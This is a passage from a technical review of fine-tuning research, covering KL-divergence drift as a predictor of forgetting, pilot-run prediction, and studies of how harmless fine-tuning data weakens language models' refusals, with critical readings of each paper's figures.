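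The two measures of drift are similar in this example, but they differ when training removes a behaviour. If the probability of reasoning fell to 0.001, KL(base‖trained) would be 5.89 nats and KL(trained‖base) only 2.29. As that probability approaches zero, KL(base‖trained) grows without limit, while KL(trained‖base) never exceeds 2.30 here. KL(base‖trained) is therefore better for detecting that a model has stopped doing something it used to do.

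It is also simple to estimate. One samples responses from the base model at temperature 1 and scores them under both models:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_\theta)\ \text{per token}\;\approx\;\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\theta}-\log \mathrm{PPL}_{0}$$

The second term is the base model's own entropy.

### Drift and forgetting in RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning, which scores responses the model generates during training, damages the model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They used dozens of combinations of settings to train Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can.

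The supervised mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs on the language model used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty.

Six benchmarks unrelated to the new task measured how much the language model forgot. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no change on these benchmarks, whereas supervised training improved it but also lowered the benchmark scores, most sharply in mathematics. Using larger models didn't help, since supervised training on the chemistry task gave the same trade-off with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

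Forgetting in the language model rose with KL(base‖trained) on the new task. A quadratic curve fitted to the results accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noisy estimates and note that the curve's errors average zero. The errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this isn't evidence for noise.

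The paper's higher R² of 0.96 comes from a toy experiment with a small image classifier. The classifier first learned from 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, it only had to name some digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Further training used only digits, and the paper measured forgetting by the drop in accuracy on clothing. This task resembles language in that many output distributions solve it perfectly, and it takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times.

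In the toy experiment, they also tested other measures of change:

| What changed | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL(base‖trained) | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL(trained‖base) | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Outputs, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The poor results for weight changes agree with Wu and colleagues' comparison of update sizes. The share of weights that training leaves unchanged was another candidate measure, but it depended on rounding. With higher numerical precision, no weights stayed unchanged, and performance was the same.

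All these measures require a trained model. The table covers only the toy classifier, so it doesn't show how KL would compare with perplexity or with weight changes in a language model.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test whether drift causes forgetting. For each picture, they calculated the label distribution closest to the base model's among those that are always correct. This distribution keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the five correct digits and gives the other digits zero probability. Supervised training on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Training on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, gave a much worse trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

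The paper doesn't report the perplexity of these labels, but we can calculate it for an idealised classifier that gives each of the five correct digits a probability of 0.2. Every correct label then has a negative log-probability of 1.61 nats, so any set of correct labels has a perplexity of 5. KL(data‖base) is 1.61 nats if the label for even digits is always 0, 0.92 if it is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and zero if all five digits are equally likely. The most harmful labels and the ideal ones would have the same perplexity, because differences in entropy exactly offset the differences in KL.

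### Why training on fresh samples limits drift

Reinforcement learning kept drift small even without a KL penalty. The always-correct distribution closest to the model is the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, as with ThinkSafe's filtered refusals. Its KL divergence from the model is 0.69 nats when half the model's responses are correct and 0.11 nats when 90 percent are.

Each round of training moves the model towards this nearby target, then samples new responses from the updated model. If the model would never write a response, that response never earns a reward, so training doesn't move the model towards it. A teacher's answers may be much further from what the model would write, and they stay fixed while the model changes.

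Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, this process ends at the distribution with the smallest KL(trained‖base) among those that are always correct. The proof also doesn't cover the divergence that best predicted forgetting, which was KL(base‖trained).

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's fresh answers and makes wrong answers less probable. Both could reduce forgetting, but the fresh sampling seems to matter more. On the chemistry task, a version that trained only on the model's fresh correct answers had about the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from a fixed set of right and wrong answers, did about as badly as supervised training.

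*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. Let π* be the ideal distribution for the new task. Supervised training minimises KL(π*‖p_θ), which penalises the model for giving low probability to outputs that are common under π*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(p_θ‖π*), which penalises the model for producing outputs that are rare under π*. The observed result is the opposite of what these objectives suggest, since supervised training should spread probability widely and so forget less.

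They resolved this with a simulation in which bell curves represent old knowledge and the new task. When the model was a single curve, supervised training did cause less forgetting. Once overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with old knowledge had fallen by 0.64 under supervised training and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the model had two curves, supervised training reduced overlap with old knowledge by 0.12, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve to the new task and barely changed the first.

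A language model with many separate abilities probably resembles the second case more. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, for mixtures like these, the reinforcement learning objective puts almost no pressure on an old part that is already correct if the old and new parts are far enough apart. But in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the model's second curve started further from the new task.

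### A weaker correlation in Retaining by Doing

Chen and colleagues also tested whether drift predicts forgetting in language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models, each on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For each task, they compared supervised training on correct answers from the base model, supervised training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher, and GRPO. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics and on two safety tests.

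The table gives the average loss on those other tasks, in percentage points, beside KL(base‖trained) for the two smallest models.

| Task and training | Llama 1B, loss | Llama 1B, KL | Qwen 1.5B, loss | Qwen 1.5B, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, own answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 25.0 |
| IFEval, teacher's answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 6.2 | 47.8 |
| IFEval, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, own answers | 34.6 | 39.3 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
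| MMLU, teacher's answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| MMLU, GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Countdown, own answers | 25.3 | 796.7 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Countdown, teacher's answers | 24.2 | 1254.7 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Countdown, GRPO | −0.6 | 70.6 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

The reported Pearson correlation across all models, methods and datasets is 0.52, and these 18 pairs alone give the same value. This corresponds to an R² of 0.27, far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*.

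Much of the difference may come from pooling the tasks. Divergences are far larger on Countdown than on the other two tasks, probably because they are summed over long responses, but the losses are not. The correlations calculated separately for each task from the table are 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough, with only six pairs per task, but they are close to what Shenfeld and colleagues found. The studies also differ in design. *RL's Razor* used a single language model, many training settings and a curved fit, while Chen and colleagues mixed two model families and estimated each divergence from 100 examples.

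The high correlations within tasks come mainly from the contrast between GRPO and supervised training. A developer choosing between datasets needs to compare supervised runs with each other, and in those comparisons drift was a poor guide to which run would lose more. The table has six comparisons between training on the model's own answers and training on a teacher's, and the run with the larger divergence lost more in only two of them. In some of the other four the gap is only a point or two, but Qwen lost 10 points more on Countdown with the teacher's answers despite a slightly smaller divergence.

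The runs on the models' own answers are also evidence against relying on low perplexity. Llama lost 34.6 points after training on its own correct MMLU answers and 28.9 after training on the teacher's, although its own answers almost certainly had lower perplexity. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting in these small models, but they also improved less on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two.

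The model writes the stored answers before training, and after some updates it would no longer write them. Chen and colleagues therefore had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each epoch. These models learned the new task about as well as those trained on the teacher's answers, or better, with little or no forgetting. Perplexity under the base model can't predict this benefit, because it covers only the first set of answers.

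However, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, it made little difference whether the student or another model had written the text. The learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting.

### Drift on which prompts?

Measuring drift on the new task's prompts is convenient, but forgetting happens on other prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an earlier task's prompts bounds how much performance the model can lose on that task. It argues that keeping the divergence small on the new task's prompts protects the earlier task only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. A model trained on refusals could change very little on harmful requests, which it already declined, and still change a lot on mathematics.

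In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) used several methods to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct new facts from synthetic news or biomedical texts. They then correlated drift on those texts with losses in instruction-following and mathematics.

| Training documents | Model | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
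|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| News | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation is computed from only six points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 or below −0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The negative values would be serious counterevidence if they were reliable, but these results neither support nor refute the relationship.

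Other results from the same experiments suggest that limiting drift on the training text isn't enough to preserve instruction following. After news training, Qwen's instruction-following score was 65.8 percent without a KL penalty and 69.8 percent with one, still well below the original 80.7. Llama scored lower with the penalty (64.9 percent) than without it (68.1 percent). Rewording the training text could also make the drop larger. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 percent after training on the original news texts, and to 49.9 percent after training on its own rewordings of them.

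A single divergence also can't show which abilities a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the task scores that had risen most during the model's earlier instruction training usually fell most during the new training. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The calculation exaggerates the link somewhat, because both the rise and the fall are calculated from the model's score before the new training. Even so, the result suggests that recently trained skills such as mathematics and instruction-following deserve the most testing.

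Two models can also drift equally far but forget different amounts. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods produced almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but the models retained 83 and 95 percent of their earlier performance. The paper measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL, so the result isn't a direct counterexample to the relationship between KL and forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes that relationship in its theory of forgetting, and applies it only to models that do equally well on the new task.

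### A short pilot run

Unlike perplexity, KL(base‖trained) reflects the training method, and it is better supported by evidence, at least for comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training. But measuring it requires a trained model, and a developer who has one can also run the benchmarks. It is therefore mainly useful for monitoring a run in progress, or as a warning about abilities that no benchmark covers.

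A compromise is to train briefly with the planned settings and use that to predict the full result. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, tested this on more than 1,300 LoRA runs of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with varying data and training settings. For each run, they trained for 100 steps and recorded features such as the slope and stability of the loss. They combined these with features of the dataset, including perplexity, and trained a predictor to estimate the MMLU score after full training. The table shows the predictor's accuracy on 370 held-out runs. The typical error is the root mean square error, in percentage points.

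| Basis of the prediction | Typical error | Predictions within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot validation loss, extrapolated | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Perplexity alone | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| 14 dataset features | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| 10 pilot features | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Slope of the pilot's loss alone | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Using the slope of the loss from the pilot run gave half the error of using perplexity, but extrapolating the pilot run's validation loss did worse than perplexity.

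Predictions from perplexity alone still had a correlation of 0.92 with the final scores. All runs started from the same model, so predicting the final score amounts to predicting the change. But the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 points implied by the reported error and R², and one run ended at 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Perplexity may have been good at identifying disastrous runs, but its typical error of 6.6 points is larger than any loss in Lee and colleagues' main comparisons of safety datasets, so it could not have ranked those datasets.

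The pilot took about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 3 GPU-hours for a full run, and doubling its length to 200 steps barely improved the predictions. Producing the finished runs that the predictor learns from takes more compute. With 400 runs of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the typical error was 5.0 points, which is half the error when predicting from perplexity but too large to detect a mild safety tax. Luo and colleagues also tested only LoRA, and MMLU measures knowledge rather than long reasoning.

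The 24 features do not include the KL divergence between the base model and the pilot model. A developer could add it with little extra computation by sampling the base model's answers to some training prompts and some mathematics problems, then scoring them under the pilot model. Measuring the divergence on both sets would show whether drift is spreading beyond the task. The developer can also run a short reasoning test on the pilot model and interpret the result without data from earlier runs.

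The right length for a pilot depends on the length of the full run. A 100-step pilot would be longer than Wang and colleagues' whole training run on STAR-1, but it would cover less than 1 percent of ThinkSafe's and might end before the learning rate there had finished rising from zero.

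## When harmless fine-tuning data weakens refusals

A pilot run can show how far a model has moved, but a developer also needs to know which abilities will get worse. Earlier sections mostly covered how safety training weakens reasoning. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, as GSM8K did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A single measure of distance would be much more useful if it could distinguish between these two outcomes.

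Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and on Dolly, a general instruction dataset with answers written by people. Both models became less safe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some kinds of harm than for others. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on grade-school mathematics, sentiment labels or code, and treats it as ordinary forgetting. Harmless training doesn't always have this effect, since training on Wu and colleagues' programming data barely changed refusals.

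### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new content weakens refusals or whether any fine-tuning would. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 14,624 questions and answers from Dolly, leaving out questions about safety. They then had the original model answer the same questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers instead. They did the same with Alpaca. They used LoRA for five epochs in each run and repeated each run with five random seeds. To measure safety, they gave the models 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used a classifier to count how many the models fulfilled.

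Training on the original answers made the model fulfil many more harmful requests, while training on its own answers reduced safety much less. When trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, the model became slightly safer after one epoch but ended slightly less safe than it began. The paper plots this remaining loss of safety but doesn't give a number. Repeated runs matter because results varied by seed. After four epochs on the original Dolly answers, the model fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of requests, a difference of about 40 requests.

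This supports the view that new content causes most of the weakening in refusals, and it fits the earlier result that a model's own samples have no systematic effect at the start of training. The new content was probably the way the answers were written, since the model already knew general questions of this kind. Human authorship can't be the whole cause, because Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model.

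Fraser and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 1B as instruction-tuned, but their link leads to the version that Meta released without instruction training. If they used that version, the original answers may have taught it to answer questions of any kind, including harmful ones, while its own answers taught it very little. The rise in harmful answers would then partly reflect better instruction-following instead of lost refusals. They also didn't measure the perplexity of either set of answers.

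### One dataset, several losses

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on samples of 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered and its accuracy on MMLU, yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and easy science questions (ARC-Easy). Each figure is an average over two seeds.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
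|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 75.3% | 70.4% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 72.6% | 55.4% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 83.7% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 86.2% | 76.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples removed most refusals but lowered MMLU by only 14 points. Using 5,000 examples didn't reduce refusals further, but it brought MMLU close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With LoRA, training on 5,000 examples removed many of the model's refusals while raising its BoolQ score. Perplexity hardly changes with sample size, so it couldn't have predicted which of these abilities would fall.

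Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are fragile because they depend on a narrow pathway near the model's output. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one during harmful requests restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for starting with a refusal rather than compliance. Training on 10 safety examples also reversed the damage from 100 Alpaca examples. The fine-tuned model apparently still detected harmful requests, but detecting them no longer led it to refuse.

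### Equal surprise, different directions

A training example's gradient is the rate at which its loss changes with each weight. Training moves the weights against the gradient to reduce the loss. Perplexity is a rough guide to the size of an update, but which behaviours change depends on the update's direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and two training examples each have a one-token response with a probability of 0.1. Both examples have a perplexity of 10. The first moves the weights by (0.6, 0.8) and the second by (−0.6, 0.8), so both updates have a length of 1. If training on harmful answers would move the weights in the direction (1, 0), the first example moves the model 0.6 units towards answering harmful requests and the second moves it 0.6 units away. Researchers usually compare directions by their cosine similarity:

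$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In this example, the two values are 0.6 and −0.6.

Gradient conflict occurs when an update from harmless data works against what safety training taught the model. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) ranked harmless examples by their gradients and by the model's internal activity, and found that some subsets weakened refusals far more than others. Guo and colleagues tested whether avoiding conflict would protect refusals. They used two existing ranking methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, and compared them with 100 random examples on the original Llama model and two versions with extra safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered after fine-tuning.

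| Extra safety training beforehand | Random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, and more damage in the sixth, by 7 points. Every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests after fine-tuning, up from 6.2 percent or less before. Some of these differences may be noise, since the paper's figures for training on 100 random examples differ by up to 4 points between its tables.

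The paper's introduction says that low-conflict and random examples cause "comparable safety collapse", which understates the difference between 54 and 83 percent. The paper later concludes that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it, which fits the results better. The paper doesn't report the perplexity of the selected examples, so the low-conflict ones might also have been less surprising.

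### Why the starting direction is not enough

Low-conflict examples may still do damage because the direction of the updates changes during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop a theory of how this could happen. They measure the damage to a safety skill by the KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned one on that skill's own prompts. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the damage is approximately

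$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's outputs change as the weights move in each direction. Two updates of the same size can therefore do very different amounts of damage. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of length 0.1 does 0.5 nats of damage in the first direction and 0.00005 in the second.

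Springer and colleagues find that for safe responses the curvature is concentrated in a small number of directions, so a random update would almost entirely miss them. In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 such directions, only about one part in 8 million of the update's squared length would fall in them. Harmless fine-tuning often damages refusals anyway, so the directions of its updates can't be random.

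Springer and colleagues' explanation is that an update can miss the sensitive directions at first, but the gradient changes as the weights move and can bend their path towards those directions. Under their assumptions, movement in those directions grows with the square of training time and the damage with its fourth power, so doubling the training time would multiply the early damage by about 16. They assume this bending in their proof and didn't measure it, because the calculation takes too much computing power. They have therefore described a possible mechanism but haven't shown that it causes the losses seen in practice.

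They also argue that the damage doesn't track how similar the training data is to the safety data. They mainly cite earlier studies for this, but their own results include a good example. They trained all the weights of two models on harmless datasets, and a judge model scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
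|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |

The mathematics problems weakened refusals the most in Qwen and the least in Llama. They are equally unlike harmful requests in both cases, so similarity of content can't explain the reversal. Perplexity might explain it, because it depends on the base model, but nobody measured it here.

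Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score that applies the formula above to a model's weight changes. For full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It missed a subset of Alpaca chosen for its damaging gradients, and it didn't clearly work for LoRA. Calculating the score requires the weight changes from a finished training run, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess a dataset's risk in advance.

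### Scoring each example by its direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score individual examples instead. They first make one copy of the model less safe and another safer, and record the direction in which the weights moved each time. For each harmless example, they then calculate the update from a single training step and compare it with the two directions:

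$$\text{risk}=\sum_m\big[\cos(\Delta W_m,\,\text{unsafe}_m)-\cos(\Delta W_m,\,\text{safe}_m)\big]$$

The sum is over the weight matrices that LoRA changes. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a surprising example doesn't get a high score merely for causing a large update.

To test the score, they ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca, formed five groups of 1,000 from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, the five models gave harmful answers to 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 percent of the test requests. The table compares the new score with five others across three models and both datasets. The gap is the average difference in harmful answers between the riskiest and safest groups. The new score has 12 tests because they used two versions of the unsafe direction.

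| What the score uses | Average gap, in points | Damage fell at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the update (new score) | 49.9 | 10 of 12 tests |
| A reward model's rating of the text's safety | 43.8 | 1 of 6 |
| Internal activity in a safety-related layer | 33.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Gradient similarity to harmful and safe examples | 6.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Size of the gradient, adjusted for length | 6.5 | 0 of 6 |
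| Internal activity in the final layer | 0.6 | 0 of 6 |

Direction alone doesn't guarantee a good score, since the earlier method based on gradient similarity did poorly. The new score's consistency is also somewhat overstated. The score depends on which weights the calculation starts from, and the researchers sometimes changed the starting weights when their first choice didn't predict the damage well. Someone screening new data couldn't do that without already knowing the results. Unlike perplexity, the new score also requires training several copies of the model.

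### What this means for perplexity

Perplexity wasn't among the five other scores. The closest was gradient size, which did poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues provided more direct evidence by also grouping Dolly's examples by response length. The shortest 1,000 responses, all under 10 tokens, had losses between about 2 and 12 nats per token, or perplexities from 7 to over 160,000. The medium-length and longest responses mostly had losses between 1 and 4.

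Yet Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1.8 percent of requests after training on the shortest responses, the lowest rate of the five length groups. Keeping only the examples with the lowest perplexity would have removed many of these responses. The result comes from one model and one dataset, and very short answers also give the model little to learn from. Still, it shows that training on high-perplexity data doesn't always weaken refusals.

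Including the size of the updates made the new score worse too. Without the adjustment for size, the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly fell from 68.7 to 12.5 points, and the group ranked riskiest did less damage than each of the next three groups.

Comparing perplexities under two different models can recover some information about direction. For small changes in the weights, Wang, Zhang and colleagues show that an example pushes the base model towards another model if that other model finds the example less surprising. Applying this to both the unsafe and the safer copy, and subtracting, gives

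$$\text{push towards unsafe}\;\propto\;\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{safer}}-\log\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

The base model's perplexity cancels out. Suppose two examples both have a log perplexity of 2.0 under the base model. The first has 2.1 under the safer copy and 1.7 under the unsafe one, a difference of +0.4, so it pushes the model towards unsafe behaviour. The second has 1.8 under the safer copy and 2.1 under the unsafe one, a difference of −0.3, so it pushes the model away from unsafe behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues use this relationship to interpret their score and don't test it as a replacement that needs less compute.

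Perplexity under the base model therefore measures how much the data differs from what the model expects, but not how it differs. It also can't distinguish a safe response from a harmful one. If a model complies with most harmful requests, as s1.1-32B did before safety training, its own harmful answers would probably have low perplexity, and a refusal might well have higher perplexity. A developer who selected safety data by low perplexity alone could keep the harmful answers, which is why ThinkSafe needs its safety filter.
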